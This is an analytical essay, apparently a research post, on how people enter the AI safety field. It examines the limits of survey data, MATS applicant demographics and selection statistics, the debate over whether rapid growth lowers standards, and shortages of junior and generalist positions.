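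The census also misses many of the newcomers this section is about. Respondents had been in the community for a median of five years, and more than 40% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences. Someone who arrived in April 2023 after reading about AI in the news, had a first post rejected and left would not have taken part. Most readers are also not entrants to AI safety. In 2024, 24% of respondents fully considered themselves part of the AI alignment community, and another 29% said they sort of did.

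### What programmes could ask

Application forms would be a much better source, because people fill them in as they try to enter the field. But the answers that MATS and BlueDot reported in 2023 and 2024 cover only how people heard of the programmes themselves. BlueDot, SPAR and 80,000 Hours' advising service don't seem to have published figures since then on where applicants first heard of AI safety.

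Figures from 80,000 Hours would be especially useful because it gets so many applications. It received 909 in 2020, 5,663 in 2022 and 9,444 in 2024. Applications grew about sixfold between 2020 and 2022, a period almost entirely before ChatGPT's release, and by two-thirds between 2022 and 2024. Advertising may explain some of the earlier growth, since 80,000 Hours was already spending heavily on it in 2022. Without data on how applicants found the service, it is impossible to tell whether fewer came from advertisements and more from the news after 2022.

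Some surveys and sign-up forms include related questions. The sign-up form for SPAR's Demo Day in December 2025 asked people how they had found out about the event, and Scott Alexander's *ACX Customer Satisfaction Survey* asked readers how they had first found his blog. Neither question establishes where people first heard of AI safety, since someone could have known about AI risk for ten years before signing up for a Demo Day. The organisers of Alignment Jam, a series of AI safety hackathons, had a more relevant survey of 70 people. They described it as basically asking "what converted you", and offered to share the results privately.

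Employers' records cover an even later stage of entry into the field. When 80,000 Hours surveyed organisations about its job board, the 45 that gave usable answers said that about 20.8% of their top candidates had come from it. People who apply through a job board have usually been interested in the field for some time, so this figure describes the last step into a job.

Programmes could fill the gap with three short questions on the first application form:

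- Where did you first come across the idea that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe?
- In what year was that?
- What did most to make you apply now?

The first question should allow only one answer, with separate options for news, podcasts, online video, books, essays and blogs, 80,000 Hours, courses, student groups, and friends or family, plus one for people who don't remember. A box for the source's name would help researchers distinguish one very popular podcast from a general rise in podcasts. People could answer all three questions in a couple of minutes.

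Surveys of where people first heard of AI safety should cover every applicant, not just those who get in. BlueDot says in *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* that it rejects more than half of the applicants to that course. If people who come from video are less prepared and so more likely to be turned away, a survey of participants would understate video's importance. Programmes should publish the number of people from each source as well as the percentages, and count first-time applicants separately.

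A programme could sort a random sample of written answers instead of reading through thousands. A sample of 400 applicants would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, enough to tell whether news and video account for 10% of first exposures or 40%.

Reading the first and last answers together would test both views. If half of the people who first heard of AI risk in 2023 or later had heard of it from the news, a podcast or a video, that would show that the mass media had become a major source of first exposure. If most of that half then said that a friend, a student group or a course had made them apply, Bergal would also be right that people and programmes turn interest into a career. If they mostly named another video or news story, or said nobody else had been involved, the case for a new route that bypasses such people and programmes would be much stronger.

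## How applicants' backgrounds changed

Programmes seldom ask applicants where they first heard of AI safety, but they usually ask about education, and some ask about gender. If news and video have brought in people whom essays and student groups would not have reached, newcomers should now be older, come from more professions and countries, and have fewer ties to effective altruism or LessWrong. Several people who run programmes describe something like this. But only MATS seems to have figures on its applicants that can be compared across several years, and those figures need careful interpretation.

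### Education

MATS grouped completed applications by education level for the five cohorts from summer 2024 (6.0) to summer 2026 (10.0). The last column of this table shows row totals, which MATS did not calculate.

| Cohort | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 (6.0) | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
| Winter 2024–25 (7.0) | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
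| Summer 2025 (8.0) | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
| Winter 2026 (9.0) | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
| Summer 2026 (10.0) | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

Between 6.0 and 9.0, the share of applicants at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%, while the share at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28%. The time of year doesn't explain this, since the doctoral share rose both between the summers of 2024 and 2025 (from 20% to 27%) and between the two winters that followed them (from 24% to 28%).

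MATS drew the opposite conclusion, that the pool was "slowly trending toward less formally credentialed applicants", with a growing bachelor's share and a shrinking doctoral one. But the bachelor's share never rose from one cohort to the next, and the decline in the doctoral share depends entirely on the 10.0 cohort, when it dropped from 28% to 8%.

That drop is probably not real. The figures for the first four cohorts add up to roughly 100%, but those for MATS 10.0 add up to only 75%. MATS left out anyone whose level of education was blank in its data, so about 550 of the 2,210 applicants are missing. If they resembled the other applicants, the true doctoral share was about 11%. If they all had doctorates or were studying for one, it was 33%. If the 8% were correct, the number of doctoral applicants would have halved, from about 360 to about 180, while total applications rose by 70%.

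The gap may come from how current students were classified. Only 2% of applicants in the earlier cohorts appear under "no college", so MATS must have counted undergraduates at bachelor's level, and it probably counted PhD students at doctoral level. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues did this for the 63 people MATS admitted in winter 2023–24, putting 28% at doctoral level although only 10% had finished a PhD. If the 2026 form listed "PhD student" as a separate answer and that answer was missed in the analysis, the doctoral share would fall to about 8%, leaving a large gap. This is a guess, but MATS could easily check it.

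It is also unclear who wrote the analysis. MATS's front page for it, dated 10 May 2026, names no author. The analysis uses MATS's internal application records, with personal details removed, and recommends changes to how MATS chooses its next cohort, so it must have come from MATS or someone working for it. The notes describe one problem as "Saved to project memory", which sounds like an AI coding agent, and an agent may have written the mistaken summary. The notes also mention a software bug, fixed in time, that would have left other columns of data empty without warning. The tables are still the best data available, but every conclusion is worth checking against them.

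Up to MATS 9.0, applicants were becoming more highly educated. That fits the claim that newcomers are older, but not the claim that they are more varied. A fellowship that attracts more people who have doctorates or are studying for them is drawing more on universities, where it already did much of its recruiting.

### Age and career stage

Programmes don't seem to publish their applicants' ages. But the share of MATS applicants enrolled as students stayed fairly level, so many of the extra doctoral applicants were probably still working on their PhDs.

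The best data on the ages of people already in the field date from spring 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes about 125 alignment researchers who answered a questionnaire from AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research. Most respondents were under 30. About 40% had been involved for two years or more, so the majority had arrived since early 2022.

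AE Studio found nearly all of these people through a post on LessWrong. One reader gave up on the survey because it was long and some of the required questions didn't interest them, and expected that those who finished it were more junior and less involved than the term "alignment researcher" suggests. AE Studio replied that the survey took about 15 minutes, that around 80% of respondents had funding for their work and that around 75% had been doing it for more than a year. 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. So most respondents did work in the field, but they may not have been typical of it. A busy senior researcher is less likely to fill in a form than a graduate student, which would make the field look younger than it was.

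By 2026, many experienced people were applying. Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for professionals moving into AI safety, received more than 700 applications for its first cohort, according to Jacob in *Lateral Workshop applications*. Because there was no earlier cohort to compare it with, this figure doesn't show whether the number of experienced applicants had grown.

*New talent is coming to AI safety*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports on interviews with 18 professionals who had entered the field or were trying to. They had an average of 15 years' experience, and some had more than 30. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Two others, one from international policy and one from government, each had more than 25 years' experience and knew several colleagues who were considering the same move. Most of the interviewees came forward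 after reading an earlier article by the interviewers, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common such people are.

Five interviewees said more professionals were coming because public discussion of AI risk was reaching people far outside the existing community, and because job losses in government, non-profits and large technology companies had left experienced people looking for work with a purpose. Only the first reason supports the view that the media have opened a new route into AI safety, since the job losses would have sent people looking for work in many fields at once.

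Money also affects who can move into AI safety. Three interviewees said they could afford months of unpaid or badly paid work, but knew others who could not. An undergraduate can often try a part-time research project without giving up a salary, whereas a lawyer with children may need savings or a grant first. More generous grants could therefore partly explain a rise in the number of older applicants.

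Who takes part in a programme also depends on whom it chooses to admit. Jones (2024) reviewed BlueDot's March 2024 alignment course in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* and reported that professionals attended an average of 7.6 sessions, undergraduates 5.9 and high school students 4.5. Jones planned to keep favouring professionals over undergraduates and to start favouring PhD students, who had produced the highest proportion of good projects. If BlueDot did this, its later cohorts would be older even if the mix of applicants stayed the same.

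Other programmes have moved towards people with jobs. ML4Good, which runs short residential bootcamps, used to aim mainly at master's and PhD students but now takes more people from industry. It changed partly because its organisers expected powerful AI sooner and wanted participants who could find a role quickly. At ARENA, a programme that teaches machine learning skills for safety work, ten of the 33 in-person participants in the fourth round had spent more than four years as software engineers at top companies. Four had a PhD-level qualification or higher.

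But recruitment of students has grown too. Kairos supported 15 student-group organisers a semester when it started and now supports more than 100. It is expanding its work with university groups because it now thinks the best students become useful within months. It has also noticed more people taking big risks to enter the field, such as by dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs, and it plans workshops for mid-career people. Because recruitment is growing among both groups, the average newcomer could be getting older or younger.

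### Previous professions

BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, the page advertising its course on the future of advanced AI, says that recent cohorts have included teachers, lawyers, engineers and community organisers. The list is meant to encourage people who aren't sure they would fit in, and BlueDot doesn't say how many participants came from each profession. The 18 professionals interviewed for the forum article came from an even wider range of fields, including healthcare, consulting and communications. Breakdowns by profession are hard to find for SPAR, student groups or policy fellowships.

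The work has also become more varied, which would attract different people even without changes in the media. In April 2026, Kairos argued that the field was now shorter of generalists than of researchers. By generalists it meant people who can start organisations, run programmes and manage projects. MATS then created a track for founders and field-builders. An experienced events manager would have had little reason to apply when the field consisted of a few hundred researchers, but might well apply now that it runs workshops all year. MATS still looks mainly technical, however, since most of its applicants for summer 2026 chose experimental work on AI models.

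Some people moved into AI safety after years in other fields. Skylar, a research manager at MATS, spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team, mostly working on in-game strategy and educating staff. He changed careers in 2025 after taking courses from BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp. His colleague Chris, who has a PhD in neuroscience, spent 12 years at Google doing quantitative research on how people use its products. Since moving into AI safety in early 2024, Chris has done independent research, taught on BlueDot's courses and mentored for SPAR.

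Two other research managers mention something they read or heard. Thomas, a marine scientist who had managed conservation programmes in South Africa, turned to AI safety after reading *AI 2027* and moving to the San Francisco Bay Area. Juan, who had designed buildings to withstand earthquakes and high winds and later led AI projects for the public sector, made the change after hearing Geoffrey Hinton speak at a discussion among Nobel laureates in 2024. You would expect stories like these if the media had opened new routes into the field, but MATS gives each only a sentence or so. Thomas's move to the Bay Area, where he could meet people in the field, may have mattered as much as what he read.

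An older newcomer may also have found the field through a route that predates ChatGPT. Rich, who works for MATS in London, discovered AI safety through 80,000 Hours when he was four months into a physics PhD. He left the PhD in early 2018 to become a software engineer, took the AI Safety Fundamentals course in 2024, and then became a MATS fellow and worked with Marius Hobbhahn. He had known about the field since well before ChatGPT, though on an application form he would have looked like a mid-career engineer drawn in by the excitement about AI.

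These five people show how varied newcomers' backgrounds can be, but they are not evidence of a trend. MATS hired them to coach researchers and manage projects, and experience in another profession helps with that work, whereas most of its applicants are trying to become researchers.

### Countries

Programmes publish little about which countries people come from, and what they do publish covers participants rather than applicants. Jones compared strong participants in BlueDot's March 2024 course with the rest. Participants counted as strong if they had a top rating on their application, a high-quality final project or a recommendation from their discussion leader. Of the strong participants whose country BlueDot knew, 94% came from countries with a GDP per person above $20,000, compared with 81% of the others.

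Jones suggested that people in richer countries might have had a better education, more time and money for their projects, or a more reliable internet connection. BlueDot decided not to consider an applicant's country, partly because considering it seemed unfair. These 2024 figures are a useful baseline, but without a later figure we can't tell whether the course has become more international.

SPAR had 309 participants in 55 countries in autumn 2025, according to Kairos. Because it is remote, nobody needs a visa or has to move to take part. But the number of countries can rise even if the balance between them hardly changes. The autumn 2025 figures would also fit a group in which half the participants lived in the United States and Britain and the other half were spread across the remaining 53 countries.

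Programmes that meet in person have spread more slowly. ML4Good has run most of its bootcamps in Europe and Latin America, and a participant in its September 2025 bootcamp in Singapore believed it was the first in Asia (*Experience report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore Sep 25*). Applicants' addresses also don't always match where they come from. *Experience report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May* is by an Indian project manager living in Germany, who would probably count as European in a table of addresses. This person had no background in machine learning, had learned about AI safety from books, articles and podcasts, and found the bootcamp on the 80,000 Hours job board.

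### Gender

The evidence of change is better for gender. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives the number of men, women and non-binary people who applied to each cohort from 7.0 onwards. MATS did not collect this information for 6.0. The percentages of women here are calculated from those counts.

| Cohort | Men | Women | Non-binary | Women as a share of those counted | Share of all applicants counted |
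|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 377 | 126 | 14 | 24% | 59% |
| 8.0 | 597 | 228 | 20 | 27% | 58% |
| 9.0 | 484 | 205 | 11 | 29% | 54% |
| 10.0 | 918 | 430 | 25 | 31% | 62% |

The share of women rose in every cohort, by seven percentage points in total, more than you would expect from chance. MATS also says the share of non-binary applicants has grown, but by its own counts that share fell slightly, from 2.7% to 1.8%. There were too few non-binary applicants for the fall to mean much.

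Around four in ten applicants are missing from these counts, which is the main weakness. If women had become more willing to answer the gender question, their share would have risen without any change in who applied. MATS also couldn't tell whether the change came from its own programme or from the wider pool of people interested in AI safety. Some of the subjects MATS has added may appeal to more women. Publishing the gender split for each research track would help settle this.

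Women made up at most 16% of the researchers AE Studio surveyed in 2024, about half their share among recent MATS applicants. Berg and colleagues described the sample as 84% male, but also said that men outnumbered women by about nine to one. Both can be true only if about 9% of respondents were women and around 7% were neither men nor women or didn't answer. AE Studio surveyed people who already worked in the field and read LessWrong, while MATS counted people who wanted to enter it, so the difference doesn't show that women's share doubled in two years.

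The data on race are too sparse to use. MATS looked at the six largest groups, but most were small in any one cohort, and many answers were missing for the 9.0 cohort.

### Ties to effective altruism and LessWrong

AE Studio surveyed LessWrong readers, so its results can't show whether the field's ties to LessWrong are weakening. BlueDot's data are a little more useful. Jones found that 20% of the people accepted for BlueDot's March 2024 course had heard of it through the effective altruism community and 15% through 80,000 Hours. Another 20% had come through referrals that BlueDot couldn't classify, some of which may also have been from effective altruists. So about a year after AI risk became mainstream news, at least a third of the people accepted for a free beginners' course had found it through effective altruism or a careers organisation that grew out of it.

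The proportion among all applicants was probably lower, since 51% of them had come on someone's recommendation, compared with 60% of those who got in. People who heard about a course from an effective altruist aren't necessarily effective altruists themselves. Nobody appears to have published the same breakdown for BlueDot's 2025 or 2026 courses, where a change should be clearest.

More recent evidence of weaker ties comes from descriptions of applicants. Jacob reviewed the applications to Lateral Workshop and found that by far the most common problem was that applicants hadn't absorbed the field's priorities, such as its focus on future catastrophes that few others are working to prevent. A regular reader of LessWrong would have been unlikely to make that mistake. In interviews for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, one professional said that hiring still relied on signals from effective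 altruism and universities, and nine candidates didn't know which signals mattered. These candidates clearly felt like outsiders, but people who feel that way may be more willing to give an interview about it.

Their lack of ties may not last. Jacob advised unsuccessful applicants to start with LessWrong, the 80,000 Hours podcast and the scenarios published by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Someone who first heard of AI risk on the news and then followed this advice could look much like an entrant from 2019 when they applied again six months later. A survey of successful applicants would then find many LessWrong readers without showing that some of them had first heard of AI risk on the news.

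Programmes would therefore learn most by asking about ties to effective altruism on a person's first application. MATS already asks applicants about their previous involvement in AI safety, including courses and research programmes, but such involvement doesn't necessarily mean that someone has ties to effective altruism. For example, Skylar had taken two AI safety courses by the time he changed career, but neither is evidence that he was involved in effective altruism.

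## Which newcomers are selected, and whether growth has lowered standards

A more varied group of applicants may not make the field more varied if programmes mainly pick people who know someone in AI safety and already share its priorities. No programme seems to have published acceptance rates by where applicants first heard of AI risk. The closest substitute is MATS's analysis of its summer 2026 programme, MATS 10.0, which shows how applicants' chances varied with who recommended them, whether they had applied before and how they ranked the dangers of AI.

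### MATS 10.0, stage by stage

| Stage | People left | Share of all applicants | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Got a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Made a mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

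A language model did the first screening, which removed only the 212 people who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. The next stage, in which a language model marked each person's materials against a scoring guide, removed far more. On the empirical track, MATS combined the marks into one score, weighted 50% for research skills, 35% for technical execution and 15% for soft skills, and about 600 people with the highest scores went through. In all, nearly two-thirds of applicants were rejected before they could choose a mentor. The mentors then tested or interviewed most of the remaining 804 and put 189 on their lists. The top 126 got offers and the other 63 went on a waiting list.

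MATS's scoring put people from other fields at a disadvantage by multiplying each applicant's research mark by 1 if their experience was directly relevant, 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and 0.6 if it was distant. If an AI researcher and a chemist whose work counted as distant had identical marks before this adjustment, the chemist's total would be a fifth lower. MATS has a good reason for this, since its fellows have only about three months to produce research, but more applicants lose marks as their backgrounds become more varied.

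Applicants interested in policy did worse after reaching the mentors. Of those who chose the policy and strategy track, 45% reached the mentors and 4% got an offer, compared with 38% and 6% of those who chose the empirical track. These groups overlap because people could choose several tracks. Even so, 107 of the 126 offers went to people who had chosen the empirical track, and a lawyer or civil servant would have had more reason to choose policy.

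### References, repeat applicants and views on risk

Applicants could name up to two referees. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. This was the largest advantage for any type of reference. Applicants with an academic referee in AI or machine learning had a smaller advantage (11.3% against 7.1%), while those with a referee from an industry unrelated to AI were ranked less often than those without one (4.4% against 9.2%). MATS's summary also describes government referees as unhelpful, but its figures show that applicants who had one did better than average.

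The raw comparison exaggerates the advantage a little because it includes 412 applicants who had no reference on record, often after dropping out of the process. Without them, the comparison is 19.6% against 8.9%, still more than double. But a reference from inside the field was not a requirement, since 140 of the 189 people on the mentors' lists did not have one.

People who had applied to MATS before also did better. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers. MATS attributes most of the gap to the early stages, but in the empirical track the mentors' choices seem to have mattered at least as much. About 49% of returning applicants in that track reached the mentors, compared with 31% of first-timers. The mentors then ranked 26% of those returning applicants and 15% of those first-timers. These percentages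 are rough, because two MATS analyses give different counts of the people at this stage, 638 and 791.

Returning applicants may have learned more between applications, or they may have been stronger to begin with, if those who came close the first time were the most likely to try again. MATS asked only whether people had applied before, not when or how far they got. About a quarter of applicants, 567 people, said they had. The remaining 1,600 or more were first-timers, and they outnumbered everyone who completed the longer application for summer 2025, so repeat applications can't account for most of the interest in MATS 10.0.

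MATS also asked applicants to put a set of AI risks in order and scored how closely they agreed with its own ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that mentors ranked 15.1% of the fifth of applicants who agreed most and 3.8% of the fifth who agreed least. The number of kinds of AI safety activity applicants had taken part in hardly predicted whether mentors ranked them. Given one applicant the mentors ranked and one they didn't, picking the one with more kinds of activity would identify the ranked applicant about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Picking the one who agreed more with MATS about risk would be right 64.6% of the time.

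This is fairly encouraging for someone who came to AI safety from the news. They can learn how the field ranks the risks from a few weeks of reading, while a list of past programmes takes years to build. A reference from inside the field is harder to get.

### Connections or experience

Such references can be a record of relevant work. A mentor who supervised someone's SPAR project for three months knows whether that person can do safety research, which a former boss outside the field does not. But they can also be a barrier. A student at Harvard or Cambridge can meet AI safety researchers at a weekly dinner, while an engineer who lives in a city with no local group and learned about AI risk from YouTube will probably have to name a former boss.

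If references measured only connections, fellows who had them should have done no better in the programme than the others. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* tested this using mentors' ratings of the winter 2026 cohort. Mentors rated the 32 fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation 7.65 out of 10 on average, and the 54 without one 7.31. Fellows with an academic referee in AI or machine learning were rated lower than those without (7.18 against 7.67), even though that kind of reference was also associated with success in the next round of applications.

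So there is weak support for reading AI safety references as a sign of experience. The difference is small and comes from one cohort. The rating also averages four marks, two of which are for knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims, and people already in the field would be expected to score well on those. MATS also found that knowing about the reference did not improve predictions once it accounted for its central reviewers' scores. Reviewers could apparently see the same strengths in the rest of the application. If so, MATS could find many of these people without asking whom they knew.

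MATS has stronger evidence that its coding test was a poor filter. In the three cohorts from winter 2024–25 to winter 2026, MATS found that test scores predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings of those admitted. Nearly everyone admitted had a good score, which makes any relationship harder to detect, but MATS still recommended giving the test little or no weight.

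The whole application did not predict ratings very well either. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that all the usable application data together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in those three cohorts. These figures are probably too high, since MATS fitted its predictions to the same 55 to 67 fellows it tested them on. MATS concluded that choosing between strong applicants was "largely guesswork". Many of the people it turned away would probably have done as well as some of those it took.

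### The dispute over fast growth

People in AI safety were arguing about growth before ChatGPT came out. A widely read 2022 memo warned that building a mass movement would lower the quality of the field. Critics of the training programmes worried that some newcomers would repeat objections answered years before, which was also one of the complaints behind LessWrong's stricter moderation in 2023. The critics thought other newcomers would defer to their teachers and never examine the arguments themselves, and expected the programmes to train more researchers than anyone could employ.

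Kidd replied for MATS in May 2023 that its selection and mentoring guarded against these problems. Applicants had to engage seriously with hard questions about AI safety. A month into the main phase, each fellow had to write a plan stating the danger they wanted to prevent, how their project would help and what they would produce. MATS told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentor thought without adopting every conclusion. It housed people from different research groups together so that they would argue, and several fellows changed mentor during the programme. On jobs, Kidd said three alumni had already started teams or organisations, including Apollo Research, that hired others.

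These were sensible precautions, but Kidd did not say whether they worked. MATS has also grown since then and begun to advertise more widely.

By late 2025, Kidd had become less worried about growth. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he wrote that he didn't really understand the concern that growth would dilute the field. He argued that if outreach brought in many weak applicants, research funders and the more advanced programmes could keep their standards high, and forums could change their moderation. He thought a larger field would do more good overall even if its average researcher were weaker.

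In the comments, a critic who had long judged applications to the Long-Term Future Fund replied that every signal selectors use becomes less reliable as a field gains money and prestige, because more people want to get in and learn to imitate whatever the selectors look for. The critic thought it obvious that the typical MATS fellow had got worse over the last few cohorts, and claimed that half the fellows couldn't really explain at the end of the programme why AI might threaten humanity's existence.

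Kidd said this was wrong. He pointed to MATS's falling acceptance rate and said that fellows' technical ability had consistently increased, as measured by mentors' ratings, coding test scores and the jobs fellows went on to. The critic replied that the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were trying to game the process. The critic also suspected that ratings were rising because more mentors now wanted little besides machine learning skill. Kidd thought this was basically correct and a good thing. He added that today's fellows probably spend much more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than fellows did three years earlier.

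Much of the disagreement is therefore about what makes a good fellow. Someone who runs excellent experiments but has never thought hard about how AI could go wrong is a success by Kidd's standard and a worrying sign by the critic's. Neither offered a measurement of how well fellows understand the arguments for AI risk. MATS could get one by asking the fellows in each cohort to write a page on why advanced AI might be dangerous, then having people mark the answers without knowing which year they came from.

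### Mentors' ratings from 6.0 to 9.0

The best available data on fellows' quality is in MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*. In every cohort from summer 2024 to winter 2026, mentors' average rating of fellows was between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, and between 25% and 35% of fellows scored 8 or more. Each of these cohorts had between 76 and 106 ratings. Cohort 10.0 had no ratings yet when MATS did the analysis in May 2026.

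This counts against a collapse in quality, but it doesn't support Kidd's claim that ratings consistently increased, unless he was including cohorts before summer 2024. The rise in coding scores also gives him little support, because those scores had little to do with fellows' later ratings. Success in finding jobs is better evidence, though it also depends on how many people employers want to hire.

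Ratings of fellows are weak evidence about the quality of applicants as a whole. Suppose a programme with 100 places gets 1,000 applicants and picks the 100 who are excellent. The next year it gets 3,000, and all the extra applicants are unprepared. If the programme still picks the 100 excellent ones, its fellows' ratings will not change, even though the average applicant is much worse. The ratings would also stay level if the extra applicants were good but the programme was no better at choosing between them.

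The ratings are an imperfect guide to the fellows too. Mentors chose most of the fellows they rated, and a mentor used to strong fellows may now expect more for a 7. MATS also found that a single overall impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation across the four marks. A mentor who likes a fellow's experiments tends to give high marks for AI safety knowledge as well. The ratings therefore can't show whether fellows have become better at research and worse at strategy, which is what Kidd and the critic disagree about.

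### The case for outsiders

Other people worry that the field is too uniform. Kidd argued in the same 2025 post that most smart people are outside AI safety, so the field needs to reach them to get new research ideas. MATS's selection could work against this. Its score for agreement about risks helps remove applicants who know nothing about the subject, but a well-read outsider who disagrees with the usual ordering of those risks would also get a low score.

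Employers may also filter for familiarity with the community. Of the seven people on the hiring side interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, five described questions about values that really tested how well a candidate knew the community, such as which events they had attended and whether they used its vocabulary. A reader with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, replied that several people had said former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. The reader found this odd because public health workers often have to act quickly without enough information.

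This prejudice also harms a field that wants to influence governments. When MATS asked employers what they needed, those hiring for policy roles said they most lacked people who had worked in government and understood how it makes decisions. John Teichman, who did the interviews for MATS, spoke to fewer people about policy than about technical research, so this finding is preliminary. Nobody seems to have tested whether outsiders bring better ideas, which would be difficult because good ideas are rare and take years to prove.

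The share of women among MATS applicants has risen, and their share among fellows should have risen similarly, because MATS found no dramatic shift from one cohort to the next in how men and women fared in selection.

### Too few posts for juniors

The worry about jobs has proved the best founded of the three. Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, and they told him that many talented juniors were arriving but there were too few senior people to supervise them. An organisation may have money for five more researchers but nobody with time to manage them. It then hires only people who need little supervision, which rules out most newcomers, however talented.

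Not every program is short of supervisors. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026, and Kidd says mentor applications are more than doubling each year. Some of those applicants may not have been good enough. Guiding a fellow for a few months takes much less time than managing an employee for years, so a fellowship can expand much faster than the employers its fellows hope to join.

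This makes it hard for everyone who finishes a fellowship to find a job. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as McAleese counted working in the whole field in 2025. That total will count some people more than once, since people often do SPAR before MATS, and other graduates will go back to a degree. But even if only a third want a job in AI safety straight away, they will far outnumber the few hundred jobs the field has been adding each year. Żurek also found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that some leave places empty.

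AI may make it even harder for juniors to enter the field. Teichman reported that experienced engineers benefit more from AI coding tools because they can tell when the code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept whatever the tools produce. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work. They would still want people who can choose a good research question, but people usually learn that skill by doing junior work under someone experienced.

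Employers in Teichman's interviews trusted a recommendation from a respected colleague more than qualifications, interviews or even publications. They gave almost no weight to professors' letters, because every professor calls their students brilliant. A fellowship is therefore valuable to a newcomer mainly as a chance to work with someone whose recommendation employers trust. Connections also probably matter more when people look for a job than when they apply to MATS, where most of the applicants mentors ranked had no referee from the field.

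In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation reported that a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a post for a programme manager or another generalist may get hundreds of applications but no more than five from people who meet the basic requirements. These include general competence, good knowledge of the field and a strong commitment to AI safety. They counted about 20 research fellowships and only seven for other kinds of work, with around 300 places between them. Kairos and Constellation were launching a programme for generalists at the time, so they had an interest in reporting a shortage, but Żurek also found that organisations struggled to fill such roles.

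### Rejected applicants and the people who hire

Generalists themselves see the shortage very differently. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) is one of the few detailed accounts of how a video brought someone into the field. In late 2025, YouTube recommended the AI in Context film about *AI 2027* to Emily Marais, a freelance web designer who was already worried about AI's effect on the profession. Marais read more, took an introductory course on effective altruism and decided to work on AI safety.

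Two career-advice services said the field needed people with those skills. Marais redesigned one organisation's website and another's events page as a volunteer, went to a conference in London, took a short BlueDot course and applied for a longer one. After six months of treating paid work as a side project, Marais had some promising leads but no contract. Marais was writing about how much unpaid effort it took to get started, enough that most people would give up first, rather than about a string of rejections. The video supplied the interest, as people who believe in the new routes would expect, but Marais then had to go through the courses, advisers and events of the old routes, which had not yet led to a job.

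Karen Maria Alston, who was trying to make a similar move, asked in a reply whether the field was choosing people who could afford a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. Another reader doubted that there was a real shortage of generalists if they had to work for months without pay to get hired. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, wanted highly skilled people but couldn't find a way to say so in an advertisement. Putting "senior" in the title might deter talented young people, and asking for experience in the same job would exclude everyone who hadn't done it yet. He could ask people he trusted for recommendations, but that "means I don't hire from outside my circle".

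Hiring managers also have little time for each applicant. One organisation interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had 670 applications for one post, and one interviewee estimated that a CV gets 30 seconds. Some applicants had used AI to match their CVs so closely to the job description that they couldn't discuss the experience listed when a recruiter called. When time is this short, a familiar name or programme is easy to look for. But at one organisation, candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

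People from outside the AI safety community are sometimes hired into the field. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the notice for a 2026 panel discussion, describes hiring for generalist work in AI safety as largely informal and dependent on referrals. But one of the speakers, Joping Chai, joined Apollo Research as an outsider, after working in consulting, online retail and Singapore's civil service.

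A rejection can end someone's interest in AI safety even when it is weak evidence about their ability. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, published in 2023, Lawrence Chan described people who had given up on the field after failing to get into SERI MATS or a similar programme, and thought they were taking the rejection too seriously. In 2015 a workshop organiser had told Chan that he was probably not good enough at maths to contribute, but he later became a researcher at the Alignment Research Center. Beth Barnes, who ran the centre's evaluations project, had twice come close to being fired. Such stories come from people who eventually succeeded, so they can't show how often a rejection is a mistake.

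Programmes could find out whether they affect people's careers by also following the applicants they reject. Laura Thomas-Walters, who specialises in evaluation, checked 17 programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) and found that none had published a comparison of accepted and rejected applicants. She suggested comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off for admission, who should be almost equally able. If those who got in were much more likely to be working in AI safety 18 months later, the programme probably made the difference. If the others did just as well, the programme would have added little to the careers of the people it chose. Most programmes are too small to do this alone, so she proposed that they combine their data.

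Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get strong people into AI safety jobs faster, whether or not they would have got there eventually. When another reader suggested giving out some places at random, Kidd objected that MATS shouldn't pick weaker fellows when the field might have only a few years left. But MATS could follow up people who narrowly missed a place without changing who gets in. It could start with the 63 people on the waiting list for MATS 10.0, leaving out any who later got a place, and see how many are working in AI safety by the end of 2027.
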